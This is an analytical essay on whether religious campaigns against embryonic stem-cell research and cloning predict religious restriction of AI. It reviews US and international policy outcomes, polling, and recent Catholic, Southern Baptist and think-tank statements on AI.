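# Does the stem-cell and cloning precedent predict religious restriction of AI?

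## What did religious opposition to stem-cell research and cloning achieve?

In the early 2000s, Catholic bishops, evangelical organizations and anti-abortion groups, mostly in the United States, campaigned against two new kinds of biological research, human cloning and work on stem cells taken from human embryos. They wanted governments to ban both, or at least stop funding them. The campaigns are a recent and well-documented case of believers trying to stop a technology, which makes them a possible guide to how religious communities will respond to artificial intelligence. How good a guide they are depends first on what they achieved, and much of what they demanded never became law.

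### How scientists obtain the cells, and what cloning adds

Embryonic stem cells can become any tissue of the body. Scientists get them from an embryo about five days old, when it is a hollow ball of one or two hundred cells. They remove the clump of cells inside the ball (the inner cell mass), which destroys the embryo, and grow the clump in a dish. The cells can then divide more or less indefinitely as a "line". One line can supply many laboratories for years, and researchers who use an existing line don't destroy any more embryos. James Thomson's group in Wisconsin made the first human lines in 1998 from embryos left over after fertility treatment.

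To make a cloned embryo, a scientist replaces the nucleus of an egg with the nucleus of an ordinary body cell and prompts the egg to divide. The resulting embryo is a near-exact genetic copy of the person or animal that supplied the body cell. Scottish researchers produced Dolly the sheep this way in 1996. In reproductive cloning, someone would place the cloned embryo in a womb to produce a baby. In research cloning, also known as therapeutic cloning, scientists keep the embryo in a dish for a few days to study it or to take stem cells that match the body-cell donor. Nobody got stem cells from a cloned human embryo until Shoukhrat Mitalipov's team in Oregon did so in 2013, so politicians were fighting over research cloning before it worked.

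Reproductive and research cloning both begin with making a cloned embryo. A legislature that wants to stop cloned babies can therefore ban making cloned embryos, which also ends research cloning, or ban only transferring them to a womb. Most of the fight over cloning was about which ban to pass. To someone who believes that an embryo has a right to life, the narrower ban looks worse than no law at all, because it allows scientists to create cloned embryos but forbids them to let any live.

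### Bush's decision of August 2001

Since 1996, Congress has used a rider on the health department's yearly budget, the Dickey–Wicker Amendment, to bar federal money for research that creates or destroys human embryos. The Clinton administration decided that the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, could still fund research on embryonic stem cells if private money paid for extracting them. NIH had announced that it would take applications on those terms, but according to California Healthline's *Bush OKs Partial Federal Funding for Stem Cell Research*, George W. Bush put the plan on hold and began a review.

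In his televised *Address to the Nation on Stem Cell Research* on August 9, 2001, Bush (2001) said that "more than 60" stem-cell lines already existed, that the embryos they came from had already been destroyed, and that federal money could fund research on those lines. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2001) ruled out funding for work on lines from newly destroyed embryos, the creation of embryos for research, and cloning for any purpose. The permitted lines had to come from surplus fertility-clinic embryos whose donors had consented and taken no payment. Under NIH's *Notice of Criteria for Federal Funding of Research* (2001), a line qualified only if scientists had started extracting the cells before the president's announcement, which NIH timed at 9 p.m. Eastern.

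Bush's policy was more restrictive than the plan he had shelved, but it was looser than existing practice, because no federal money had yet gone to research on human embryonic stem cells.

The federal funding restriction proved tighter in practice than it sounded when it was announced. Late in 2001, The Scientist's *News Notes* counted 72 lines on the new federal registry, but many were at an early stage of development. The University of Wisconsin's licensing arm offered five, of which one was ready to ship. Jim Battey, who led NIH's stem-cell task force, later conceded to Agres, in *Coming clean on stem cells*, that listing 71 lines as eligible "probably was misleading". By 2007 the registry had grown to 78 eligible lines, but scientists could obtain only 21 of them, according to *Stem Cell Research*, a briefing for Congress (Johnson and Williams, 2007). Researchers also worried about the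 quality of those 21 and how long they would last.

The decision applied only to federal funding. Companies, foundations and state governments could still destroy embryos to make new lines, and no federal law has ever banned the research itself. Universities with both federal and other funding had to keep their federally funded equipment separate, which added inconvenience and expense. Still, the economist Jeffrey Furman and colleagues estimated in 2012 that American output in the field fell 35 to 40 percent below its expected level in the first years of the policy, then recovered later in the decade as more funding became available.

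Christians disagreed about all of this. Bush said in the address that people "of the same faith" were reaching different conclusions. The National Right to Life Committee, the country's best-known anti-abortion organization, told its supporters about the decision under the headline *Bush Blocks Stem Cell Funding That Would Destroy Embryos*, and James Dobson of the evangelical group Focus on the Family welcomed it. Bishop Joseph Fiorenza, then president of the US Catholic bishops' conference, called the compromise morally unacceptable because the government would now support research that depended on destroyed embryos. The Presbyterian Church (USA) and the United Church of Christ supported research on surplus embryos, as did the main Orthodox Jewish bodies. The country's largest church therefore rejected the most important restriction of the period as too weak, while several Protestant denominations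 thought it too strict.

### The President's Council on Bioethics

In the same address Bush promised an advisory council, and he created it by executive order in November 2001. The President's Council on Bioethics had up to 18 members, all appointed by Bush. Its role was to advise him on ethical questions that advances in biomedicine might raise, and it could not make rules. Its first chairman, Leon Kass of the University of Chicago, had long opposed cloning. The other members included the Catholic legal philosopher Robert George and the Lutheran theologian Gilbert Meilaender, but also the political philosopher Michael Sandel and working scientists such as Elizabeth Blackburn, Janet Rowley and Michael Gazzaniga. Critics thought the selection was biased. The bioethicist Leslie Meltzer later accused the council of passing off a religious and political agenda as a concern for dignity.

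Its report *Human Cloning and Human Dignity*, published in July 2002, only partly fits that charge. All 17 members who took a position wanted a permanent ban on reproductive cloning. On research cloning, ten recommended a four-year moratorium and seven favored allowing the work under regulation. Several of the ten would have preferred a permanent ban, but the moratorium was the strongest measure a majority would support, which disappointed conservatives. In April Bush had publicly urged the Senate to ban both kinds of cloning permanently, but three months later his own council, under a chairman who shared his view, would not go that far. Congress never enacted the moratorium. In 2009 the Obama administration dissolved the council and set up another that it expected to offer practical policy options.

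### The federal cloning ban that never passed

In July 2001 a Massachusetts company, Advanced Cell Technology, announced that it would try to make cloned human embryos for their stem cells. On July 31 the House of Representatives voted 265 to 162 to make all human cloning, whether for research or reproduction, a federal crime punishable by up to ten years in prison and a civil fine of at least a million dollars. Members had first rejected, 249 to 178, a substitute that would have outlawed only reproductive cloning. The House passed the full ban again in February 2003, 241 to 155.

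The Senate never voted on the House bill. Late in 2001, senators agreed to postpone the debate, as The Scientist's *News Notes* recorded. When they returned to it in 2002, they had two rival bills. Sam Brownback, a Kansas Republican, and Mary Landrieu, a Louisiana Democrat, sponsored the House's version. Dianne Feinstein and others, including Orrin Hatch, a Mormon and a firm opponent of abortion, backed a bill to ban reproductive cloning and protect research cloning. Neither side could get the 60 votes needed to end debate.

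Each side preferred no law to the one the other side wanted. In 2007, anti-abortion groups opposed a House bill that would have banned only reproductive cloning, because it would have let scientists create cloned embryos as long as they then destroyed them. The bill failed, 204 to 213. The United States therefore still has no federal statute against cloning a baby, which nearly everyone in the debate said they wanted to prevent. The Food and Drug Administration has claimed since 1998 that any such attempt would need its permission. Among the states, Arkansas, Indiana, North Dakota and South Dakota outlawed both reproductive and research cloning, while California, Connecticut and New Jersey outlawed only reproductive cloning.

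### Bans abroad

Other countries legislated more easily, though they drew the line in different places. Germany had banned both kinds of cloning under its Embryo Protection Act of 1990, well before Dolly. France and Canada banned both in 2004. Britain made reproductive cloning a crime in 2001 and licensed research cloning. Australia banned both in 2002, then allowed research cloning four years later. Religious campaigning can hardly explain all of these laws, since the German one owes at least as much to the memory of Nazi medicine as to the churches.

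The Council of Europe, the continent's main human-rights body, opened a protocol against cloning for signature in 1998. States that ratify it must prohibit any attempt to create a human being genetically identical to another. Each state may define "human being" for itself, so the protocol bans reproductive cloning but leaves research cloning to national law. The parent treaty, the 1997 Convention on Human Rights and Biomedicine, goes further and forbids the creation of embryos for research. Neither Britain, which found the convention too strict, nor Germany, which found it too lax, signed it.

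The American deadlock repeated itself at the United Nations. France and Germany proposed a treaty against reproductive cloning in 2001, and it could probably have passed on its own. The United States, Costa Rica and the Holy See insisted on a treaty against both reproductive and research cloning. In November 2003 a committee of the General Assembly voted 80 to 79 to postpone the matter, and delegates eventually gave up on a treaty. In March 2005 the Assembly instead adopted a declaration, by 84 votes to 34 with 37 abstentions, that asks states to prohibit all forms of human cloning "inasmuch as they are incompatible with human dignity". The declaration is not binding, and a government that considers research cloning compatible with human dignity can conclude that the clause does not cover it. Britain, Belgium and China voted against the declaration and carried on with research cloning.

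### How the funding limits came undone

California made the first large breach in Bush's policy in November 2004, when 59 percent of voters approved Proposition 71. The measure let the state borrow $3 billion for stem-cell research and set up an institute that planned to spend about $300 million a year. By comparison, NIH spent $39 million on human embryonic stem-cell research in 2005. Lawsuits delayed most of the California money until 2007, and voters added another $5.5 billion in 2020. In 2006, voters in Missouri, a far more conservative state, narrowly approved a constitutional amendment protecting the research.

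Congress then turned against the funding limit. In May 2005 the House voted 238 to 194 to fund research on new lines from surplus embryos, and in July 2006 the Senate agreed, 63 to 37, with the support of the Republican majority leader, Bill Frist. Bush blocked the bill with the first veto of his presidency. On the same day he signed a bill that no one in either chamber had voted against (Bush, 2006, *Remarks on Signing the Fetus Farming Prohibition Act*). It forbids the use of tissue from fetuses gestated for research, which nobody was known to be doing. A Democratic Congress sent him a second funding bill in 2007. He vetoed that too, and issued an executive order encouraging ways of getting similar cells without destroying embryos. By then majorities in both chambers, under both parties, had voted to end the limit, but it survived because Bush vetoed the bills and their opponents had just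 enough votes to prevent an override.

Barack Obama lifted Bush's funding restriction by executive order on March 9, 2009. NIH could now fund work on new lines, provided they came from surplus fertility-clinic embryos that the donors had given freely. It still could not fund work on lines from cloned embryos or embryos made for research. Opponents went to court, and in August 2010 a federal judge ruled that the Dickey–Wicker Amendment barred all of this funding, because obtaining the cells requires destroying an embryo. The Scientist's *Stem cell ruling lamented, appealed* reported that Francis Collins, then NIH's director, told reporters more than $50 million in grants would miss their annual renewal. The ruling would have restricted funding more than Bush ever did, but an appeals court suspended it within weeks and overturned it the following year.

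### Federal policy in 2026

Obama's order and the amendment are both still in force. Together they allow NIH to fund research on approved lines but not the destruction of embryos to make new ones. In January 2026, NIH stopped reviewing new lines and asked the public whether newer methods could replace embryonic cells, especially induced pluripotent stem cells, which scientists make by reprogramming ordinary adult cells (NIH, 2026). Grant holders may still use the 503 lines already approved. The pause has little effect on researchers for now, because NIH had approved no new line since December 2023 and applications had been falling.

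On April 24, the last day for comments, 23 anti-abortion members of Congress asked NIH to "permanently end" applications for new lines and to stop funding the research, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anti-abortion Republicans call on NIH to stop human embryonic stem cell research* (2026). Senator Roger Wicker, whose name is on the 1996 amendment, co-led the request. The text that Senator Grassley of Iowa posted on his website (2026) also asks NIH to shut down the registry. The International Society for Stem Cell Research, which has nearly 5,000 members, urged the agency to keep funding the research. In September, NIH's *News & Announcements* page still described the pause and listed no later decision.

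Most of the lasting federal limits apply to public funding. Every attempt to make embryonic stem-cell research or cloning a federal crime failed.

| Outcome | Limit |
|---|---|
| Lasted | The bar on federal money for creating or destroying embryos in research (1996) |
| Lasted | The federal law against fetus farming (2006) |
| Lasted | Bans on both kinds of cloning in Germany, France, Canada and a few US states |
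| Lasted | Britain's ban on reproductive cloning and the Council of Europe protocol |
| Reversed | Bush's restriction of federal money to lines begun before August 9, 2001 (ended 2009) |
| Reversed | Australia's ban on research cloning (ended 2006) |
| Never passed | A US federal ban on cloning, of either kind |
| Never passed | The council's four-year moratorium on research cloning |
| Never passed | A binding UN treaty on cloning |
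| Still only a demand | An end to all federal funding of embryonic stem-cell research |

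## Why did that opposition succeed where it did?

Opponents of embryo research won limits on federal funding but no federal ban on cloning or on the research itself, and a good explanation has to cover both outcomes. Scholars and participants have credited the results to the embryo as a definite thing to defend, religious groups that knew how to lobby, voters who cared about the issue, a sympathetic president, government control of research money, and allies outside the churches. The evidence is much stronger for some of these factors than for others.

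### What political scientists mean by morality policy

Political scientists call a policy a "morality policy" when people fight over it as a matter of basic right and wrong, as they do over abortion or the death penalty. Tatalovich and Wendell (2018), in *Expanding the scope and content of morality policy research*, trace the working definition behind most studies to the political scientist Christopher Mooney. Under his definition, a policy qualifies if at least one side believes that it threatens their core values, even if the other side talks only about jobs or cures. Mooney also expected such issues to catch the public's attention and draw in ordinary people, because nobody needs much technical knowledge to take a side.

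Embryonic stem-cell research easily passes the main test, since one side thought it killed human beings. It does less well on simplicity. People may need no biology to judge whether killing an embryo is wrong, but they do need it to judge what the cells might cure, and those who had followed the debate tended to favor the research. In Pew Research Center's *Declining Majority of Americans Favor Embryonic Stem Cell Research* (2008), 62 percent of those who had heard a lot about the issue supported the research, against 33 percent of those who had heard nothing. The theory also draws little on this case. Tatalovich and Wendell searched three journals for the years 2001 to 2015 and counted 26 items on abortion, two on embryo or stem-cell research and one on cloning.

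For Western Europe, Isabelle Engeli, Christoffer Green-Pedersen and Lars Thorup Larsen use a narrower definition, which covers only decisions about death, reproduction and marriage. In *The Two Worlds of Morality Politics*, they argue that these issues cause major political conflict only in the "religious world", the countries where the party system already divides religious from secular parties. In the "secular world", the same issues come up one at a time and parties mostly leave them alone. Thomson (2013), reviewing the three scholars' book for the London School of Economics, contrasts Spain, where parties fought over all these issues, with Britain, where they hardly appear in manifestos and Tony Blair's government presented embryo research as good for British science. Donley Studlar's chapter in the book that Engeli co-edited puts the United States in the religious world.

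This theory predicts which countries will have a heated public fight, but not who will win it. Germany passed one of the strictest laws with relatively little religious-secular conflict, which shows that strict limits can pass without such a fight.

### The embryo and the abortion movement

According to Banchoff (2008), in *Stem Cell Politics in Germany and the United States*, the Catholic Church first objected to in vitro fertilization (IVF), in which doctors combine egg and sperm outside the body, on the grounds that it interfered with natural procreation. But IVF worked, and infertile couples wanted it. From the mid-1980s the American bishops and their anti-abortion allies shifted their focus to the destruction of embryos in research, where they could use an argument their movement already believed, that the embryo has a right to life.

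Conservative writers openly acknowledged the connection to abortion. Adam Wolfson (2003), then editor of the policy journal The Public Interest, listed three worries about biotechnology. It would break basic moral rules, it would change how people think about parenthood and family, and it might bring on a "posthuman" age. Wolfson thought that control over the genes of the next generation deserved the most attention. But conservatives were most concerned about the embryo, partly because legally protecting embryos in laboratories would cast doubt on *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 Supreme Court ruling that established a right to abortion. Wolfson saw "some truth" in the charge that the research debate was a stalking horse for the abortion debate.

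Yuval Levin (2003), who worked on the staff of the President's Council on Bioethics, described the same alliance from the other side. He wrote that bioethics had joined the pro-life movement to conservatives whose main concern was the general culture and who feared a "Brave New World" of manufactured children and mood-altering drugs. The alliance gave pro-life groups intellectual allies, and the two federal limits that lasted, on embryo research and on fetus farming, both protect embryos or fetuses. The cultural conservatives gained much less, because their worries about designer babies and human enhancement led to no comparable limits. The opposition seems to have done better where it had something definite to defend.

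It wasn't enough, though. IVF routinely leaves surplus embryos, and the Catholic Church condemns it, yet no serious federal restriction followed. The difference is probably that IVF had already produced babies and grateful parents, while stem cells still offered only hope. David Gushee, a Southern Baptist ethicist, told Beliefnet, a religion website, that there had been "some outcry" over the first test-tube baby before mainstream voices decided that people would get used to it.

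Opponents of abortion also disagreed about the moral status of embryos in the lab. The Mormon church condemns abortion but took no position on stem cells, and all five Mormon senators supported the research. One of them, Orrin Hatch, concluded that "being pro-life means helping the living" (quoted in Banchoff). Under Jewish law, an embryo in its first 40 days is "simply water", according to the Associated Press' *Stem Cell Decision Exposes Religious Divides* (2009).

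The focus on the embryo also hindered efforts to ban cloning. Levin reports that over 90 percent of Americans opposed cloning children when the idea first became realistic, and 87 percent still did in December 2002. But Wolfson observed that many in the pro-life camp thought cloning a baby less objectionable than cloning an embryo for research, because at least the aim was a living child. That preference helps explain why Congress passed neither ban.

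### A few organizations did most of the lobbying

Aaron Roth interviewed officials of five Christian bodies for a 2004 master's thesis, *Lobbying by Religious Organizations in the United States on Embryonic Stem Cell Research*, and found that only the Catholic bishops' conference had lobbied hard on stem cells. The other four were the United Methodist Church, the Evangelical Free Church, the Christian Reformed Church, and the National Council of Churches, an association of 36 denominations. All five except the National Council had campaigned on abortion in some form, although in the Evangelical Free Church only individual congregations had done so. The National Council's members disagreed too much to take a position on abortion.

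The Catholic opposition was well organized. The bishops had a lobbying office in Washington and testified before congressional committees. Each diocese had a pro-life director, who received alerts about coming bills and generated letters to members of Congress. Richard Doerflinger, the bishops' main spokesman on the issue, told Roth that there were few subjects on which the church was as well organized. The bishops also lobbied for research on cells from other sources, including $10 million for a national umbilical-cord blood bank, which gave friendly politicians something to say about cures.

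The other churches had barely begun work on the issue. The United Methodists employed five full-time political advocates but had sent their members no alerts on stem cells, and in 2004 they voted to support research on surplus IVF embryos. The National Council asked its member churches about their policies on biotechnology, and none thought its own was adequate. The Christian Reformed Church's governing synod declined to adopt a committee's recommendation against killing embryos. Roth blames a shortage of money and expertise, and the promise of cures, which made it harder to campaign for an embryo in a dish than for a fetus.

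Roth's five interviews are a small sample, and several of the bodies most likely to be active declined to be interviewed. Roth adds the Southern Baptist Convention from published sources, noting that it urged Congress in 1999 to keep its funding ban. Among lay organizations, the American Family Association asked its supporters to contact Bush before his 2001 decision, and in 2004 it joined Concerned Women for America and others in an unsuccessful push for cloning bans in Louisiana. The Christian Coalition, a leading group of the religious right, said it was satisfied with Bush's compromise and then went fairly quiet.

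Other religious groups supported the research. *Religious Groups' Official Positions on Stem Cell Research* (Liu, 2008) lists the Episcopal Church, the Unitarian Universalists and all the major Jewish movements as supporters, though some attached conditions. Muslim and Buddhist authorities disagreed among themselves. So the opposition got as far as it did with two large churches and a set of anti-abortion groups, without a united religious front. This suggests that broad agreement among believers matters less than having a few organizations that already know how to lobby.

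### Did the activists lead the people in the pews?

An ABC News/Beliefnet poll published in June 2001 found that Catholics supported stem-cell research by 54 percent to 35 and white evangelicals by 50 to 40, even though their leaders opposed it. John Green, a political scientist at the University of Akron, suggested that if Bush limited the research, grateful activists might persuade "the religious folks in the pews" to oppose it too.

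| Poll | Subject | White evangelicals in favor | White Catholics in favor |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2001, ABC/Beliefnet | The research | 50% | 54% (reported for Catholics) |
| July 2001, ABC/Washington Post | Federal funding | 47% | 65% |
| 2002, Pew | Research versus embryos | – | 43% |
| 2005, Pew | Research versus embryos | 32% | 61% |
| About 2006, Pew | Research versus embryos | 44% | – |
| August 2007, Pew | Research versus embryos | 31% | 59% |

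White evangelicals seem to have moved toward their leaders. The shift had started by late July 2001, when Beliefnet's *Life Support* (2001) reported them split 47 to 47. By August 2007 they opposed the research by 57 percent to 31, and 68 percent of those who attended church every week opposed it. Tatalovich and Wendell report that political scientists who studied the stem-cell debate found that moral language from leaders can turn a policy question into a moral one for ordinary people.

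But the polls don't prove that this happened. Pew asked people to choose between the research and the potential life of embryos, while ABC's question described both the possible treatments and the objections. Doerflinger complained that the ABC question ignored other options for the embryos, such as donating them to another woman. Support also didn't change steadily. Pew Research Center's *Evangelical Support for Stem Cell Research* recorded a 12-point jump in a single year, to 44 percent, before support fell again. Both political camps exploited this confusion. In 2006, Senator Feinstein cited 72 percent support for stem-cell research, while the Catholic bishops had a poll in which six in ten opposed funding it (Levin 2008).

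Catholics fit Green's suggestion badly. Their church had the best lobbying operation but one of the least persuaded memberships. White Catholics' support for funding the research rose by 11 points in the five weeks after the June poll, even though Pope John Paul II condemned the research during that time. Their support for the research itself rose by 18 points from 2002 to 2005, according to Religion News Service (2005). Weekly Mass-goers were less supportive, at 46 percent in 2007, but the bishops had hardly persuaded even them as a group.

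Lawmakers still listened, probably because the opponents cared more. Pew Research Center (2006) reports that in a 2005 poll, 52 percent of opponents named religion as the biggest influence on their view, compared with 7 percent of supporters. Green advised in 2001 that Bush might not want the bishops "beating up on you over an issue most people don't care about". But in Pew Research Center's *John Green Addresses Religious Dynamic in Stem Cell Politics*, Green later said stem cells were a less intense issue than abortion or gay rights.

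In the early 2000s, around one in six or seven registered voters told Gallup they would vote only for candidates who shared their view on abortion. (In 2024 it was 32 percent, and by then supporters of legal abortion were more likely than opponents to say so.) If abortion itself decided the votes of about 15 percent, stem cells alone can hardly have decided many. A politician who crossed the bishops on stem cells was really risking trouble with anti-abortion voters.

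### The president, the money and the secular allies

Bush best explains the timing, since the limit on new lines depended on his vetoes. Banchoff notes that by 2008 both candidates to replace him wanted to fund research on surplus embryos. But conservative Christians had already spent two decades before he took office making this kind of research awkward for presidents to fund. In 1979 a federal advisory board found some embryo research acceptable, and the Reagan administration declined to act on its advice. Clinton rejected part of a similar report in 1994, after the Catholic bishops and their allies protested.

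Public funding was also the easiest thing to stop. A cloning ban needed a new law, which the Senate could block. To withhold funding, opponents needed only a president willing to refuse it, or a paragraph in a budget bill that had to pass anyway. A funding limit is also easier than a ban for everyone else to accept. People who are unsure whether an embryo is a person can still agree that taxpayers who think it is shouldn't have to pay for destroying it, and companies can carry on with their own money.

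Opposition went further in Germany because it had a broader coalition. The Embryo Protection Act made destructive embryo research a crime in both private and public laboratories, with prison terms of up to three years. An expert commission had proposed allowing some research on surplus embryos, but parliament rejected that. Germans practice religion much less than Americans do, but the Catholic and Protestant churches issued a joint declaration, the first of its kind, and the Christian Democrats, most Social Democrats and the Greens took the same side. The memory of Nazi eugenics influenced all of them. In the United States, Banchoff writes, the secular left almost uniformly supported the research.

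That coalition's opposition later softened. In 2002 the German parliament voted 340 to 265 to let scientists import stem-cell lines made before that January, and in 2008 it moved the cut-off to May 2007. By then the head of the main Protestant church supported the change, as did Chancellor Angela Merkel. Parliament kept the ban on destroying embryos in Germany. That ban, which also had secular supporters, survived after the churches no longer agreed, whereas Bush's policy ended with his presidency.

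American opponents had secular allies on some questions. The New Atlantis' *Bioethics Without Ethics*, a review of a book by the bioethicist Jonathan Moreno, repeats his observation that left-wing environmentalists often side with religious conservatives against genetic engineering. On embryonic stem cells, this alliance was never strong. In *Embryo Politics* (2011), which compares four countries over four decades, Banchoff complains that partisan and religious-secular polarization crowded out serious thought about what we owe embryos.

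J. Benjamin Hurlbut's history *Experiments in Democracy* (2017) looks instead at who set the terms of the American debate. Hurlbut argues that, from the 1970s onward, official ethics bodies decided which arguments were suitable for public use and tended to let scientists define what an embryo was before anyone discussed its moral standing. If Hurlbut is right, religious opponents were often arguing in terms that others had chosen, which would help explain why they did better at blocking funding than at persuading expert panels.

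### How the issue faded

By 2018 the stem-cell debate had almost disappeared from national politics. *What Happened to Bioethics?* (Levin 2018) gives several reasons. Obama had thrown out Bush's compromise, so there was no longer a presidential policy to fight over. The cures hadn't come, although John Edwards had promised in the 2004 campaign that under a President Kerry people like the paralyzed actor Christopher Reeve would walk again. Scientists could also now use reprogrammed adult cells instead of embryonic ones. In 2018 NIH expected to spend $266 million on human embryonic stem cells, up from $88 million in 2008, but it expected to spend 50 percent more on reprogrammed cells than on embryonic ones.

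Levin gives Bush's policy part of the credit for those cells, because it pushed researchers toward alternatives. That is hard to accept in full, because Shinya Yamanaka's laboratory in Kyoto did not depend on American grants. It reprogrammed mouse cells in 2006 and human cells in 2007, the same year that James Thomson's group in Wisconsin reprogrammed human cells. Levin's other explanation is luck, which is less flattering to the campaign he took part in. He writes that the evidence of the stem-cell years is that Americans, if forced to choose between medical progress and the embryo, "might well make the wrong choice", and he considers it lucky that reprogramming meant they didn't have to choose.

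## Does AI give religious groups anything as definite as the embryo to defend?

Opponents of embryo research could name a specific act, say whom they believed it killed, and ask a legislature to ban it. Religious bodies have written a good deal about AI since 2019, but most of it is about using the technology well. They condemn few things that a law could forbid, though some narrower targets are starting to emerge.

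One evangelical writer expected the fight over cloning to lead to one over AI. In Christianity Today's *Biopolitics* (2006), the columnist called the cloning and stem-cell debates "a forerunner" of a much larger culture war, which would move from taking human life to making it and finally to "faking human life". The column doesn't explain what faking life would involve, but another in the same series that month was about "godlike, massively intelligent machines". The columnist also insisted that social conservatives "are not Luddites" and don't object to technology as such. That remark has held up better than the forecast. Machines that imitate people are now everywhere, and churches worry about the imitation, but their leaders have mostly asked people to use the machines carefully.

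### What Pope Leo condemns

The Catholic Church lobbied harder than any other church against embryo research, so its position on AI matters. Pope Leo XIV devoted his first encyclical, a formal letter of papal teaching, to AI and published it on May 25, 2026. *Magnifica humanitas* (2026), a guide to the letter from the Catholic Bishops' Conference of England and Wales, notes that he signed it on the 135th anniversary of *Rerum novarum*, Leo XIII's encyclical on industrial labor. The date suggests that he sees the earlier encyclical as a model. Leo XIII wanted employers to treat factory workers fairly but didn't ask for factories to be closed.

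In *Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo XIV (2026) writes that technology is not "a force antagonistic to humanity" (paragraph 4) and is not "inherently evil" (paragraph 9), but he calls abortion and euthanasia gravely wrong (paragraph 55). In Catholic teaching, no good motive can justify an act that is wrong in itself, and bishops can tell Catholic lawmakers to oppose such an act. Catholics must judge each use of a tool that can serve good or bad ends, and they can disagree about those judgments. Leo does say that technology is "never neutral", but his reason is that it takes on the character of the people who design, finance, regulate and use it.

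Pope Leo's strongest phrase is that AI must be "disarmed". In paragraph 110 he applies it to economic and intellectual competition as well as military rivalry. To disarm AI is to reject the assumption that technical power gives its owners "the right to govern", but this "does not mean rejecting technology". According to the Pontifical Mission Societies' *Pope Leo Issues 'Magnifica humanitas' Urging the Disarmament of AI*, he acknowledged at the launch that the phrase was forceful and said the moment needed words capable of "awakening consciences". The phrase may do that, but no legislature could enact it as it stands.

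Leo rejects some things without qualification. He writes that no algorithm "can make war morally acceptable". He also says that humanity "must never be replaced or surpassed", in criticism of transhumanists, who hope to overcome human limits by technical means. He condemns slavery in all its forms and counts people who mine rare earths for digital technology among its victims. But war and slavery are much older than AI, and being surpassed is an outcome people could reach in many ways.

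He mainly wants governments to regulate AI. He asks for laws that make someone accountable at every stage of a system's development, for independent oversight, for protection of personal data, and for openness about how platforms choose what people see. He wants countries to agree on strict limits for AI weapons. He also objects to leaving the ethics of AI to its makers, and building better morals into the systems won't satisfy him "if that morality is determined by a few". A bishop could support almost any moderate AI bill by quoting from this list. In the stem-cell fight, by contrast, the bishops had a single demand, that scientists stop destroying embryos, and every diocese could repeat it.

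### What Southern Baptists leave to judgment

The Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, also opposed embryo research. Its leaders have produced three main texts on AI, which all leave most decisions to the reader.

The first came in April 2019 from the convention's public-policy arm, the Ethics & Religious Liberty Commission (ERLC). By the ERLC's own count, more than 60 evangelical leaders signed it. The Christian Post's *Evangelicals unveil statement on artificial intelligence, say the Church needs to engage* describes 12 articles, on subjects including privacy, sexuality and public policy, and a warning that Christians must not fear the future. Many of the signers' denials concern the nature of AI. Christianity Today (2019) quotes their view that technology "is not a moral agent", and in the statement's last article they deny that AI will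 ever equal human beings in worth.

A few denials are about conduct. The signers reject "manipulative and coercive" uses of data and say that a person's consent alone does not justify a use. They also say that no government or company should use AI to violate God-given human rights. Lawmakers could build on those principles, but they would have to decide for themselves what counts as manipulation and which rights are God-given.

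In June 2023, delegates to the Southern Baptist Convention's annual meeting passed a resolution, *On Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technologies*. The Baptist Paper's *SBC messengers adopt historic resolution on the ethics of AI* (2023) cites an ERLC spokesperson who called it the first definitive statement on AI ethics by a national denomination. The resolution asks civic, industry and government leaders to develop, regulate and use AI "with the utmost care and discernment", and encourages users to be honest and never to deceive others for unjust gain. The delegates wanted to avoid both "uncritical embrace" and "fearful rejection". They named no product or practice that the state should stop, although Southern Baptists had asked for a prohibition on embryo research.

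The firmest rules are for clergy. Southern Baptist pastors, professors and agency representatives met in April 2026 to work on the *Brentwood Statement on Artificial Intelligence and Christian Ministry* (2026), which Lifeway, the denomination's publishing arm, released in June. They say AI should never replace counseling, personal discipleship or mentoring. They also say ministers must not pass off a machine's work as their own, should discuss their use of AI openly with their congregations, and should be very careful about uploading members' personal information.

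None of this needs a law to enforce it, and ministers may still use AI for research, brainstorming and editing if they do so wisely. A church that accepts its pastor's use of AI is unlikely to campaign against the technology itself. The tone is mild even though Lifeway also cites its own 2026 survey, in which 61 percent of American Protestant churchgoers were concerned about AI's influence on Christianity.

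### A private successor to Bush's council

In November 2023, a few weeks after President Biden issued an executive order on AI, M. Anthony Mills of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argued in The New Atlantis that regulation was too narrow a response. Mills's article, *A President's Council on Artificial Intelligence*, said that regulators ask whether a system is safe and fair but have no vocabulary for asking what it is for. Mills wanted the White House to create an advisory council modeled on George W. Bush's bioethics council.

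No president has done so. AEI launched its own council, led by Mills, on February 23, 2026 (Gervasini, 2026, *Council on AI ethics formed to balance innovation with human dignity*). Its 19 members include Yuval Levin, who worked on the staff of Bush's council, and Benjamin Hurlbut, who has criticized earlier ethics bodies for letting scientists define the question. Several others are theologians. Mills said the council would welcome dissent and write for parents, teachers and business leaders as well as lawmakers.

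Like AEI's council, Bush's bioethics council couldn't make rules, but it advised a president who could veto a bill or withhold money. Nobody in government has to respond to AEI's council, but a new president can't dissolve it the way Obama dissolved Bush's. Being outside government may also matter less than it seems, because Congress never enacted the moratorium on research cloning that Bush's council recommended.

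The council's first report appeared in the summer of 2026. Its main author, Brian Boyd, is a Catholic theologian who also works as US faith liaison for the Future of Life Institute, an organization that campaigns for limits on AI. In *Offloading Ourselves*, Boyd borrows a method from Leon Kass, the first chairman of Bush's council, who wrote of "the wisdom of repugnance" when arguing against human cloning. Under this method, a gut reaction against a technology proves nothing but may point to something worth protecting. Boyd applies it to AI sermons, lesson plans, lovers and targeting systems, and asks in each case what people might lose.

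The report proposes no bans. In The Hastings Center's *Don't Settle for Plastic Flowers*, Nancy Berlinger, a bioethicist who had commented on a draft, compared the report to *Being Human* and *Taking Care*, two of the more reflective reports from Kass's bioethics council. The council also reported on cloning within months of starting work, and in that case it had a specific act to vote on.

### Is AI too broad to forbid?

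Mills's essay also provides material for an argument that AI is too diffuse for the kind of campaign that opponents of embryo research ran. AI is a field of research and a collection of technologies used in areas as different as drug discovery, warfare and art. Experts disagree about what intelligence is, which technical approach will succeed, and whether a machine with general human abilities is close, distant or impossible. Mills doesn't conclude that AI can't be banned. But a ban has to specify an act that police and courts can recognize, and "using AI" is far too broad.

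Even a single troubling case can be hard to turn into a rule. Boyd describes Calvin Alexander, a nearly blind prisoner in Louisiana who lost his chance of a parole hearing because of a computer-generated risk score. It is not obvious what made this wrong. Perhaps Alexander deserved parole, or perhaps the problem was that the score made his good conduct in prison irrelevant, or that no human being made the decision. Each answer would lead to a different law. The scoring system was also a simple algorithm, so a law against advanced AI would not have covered it.

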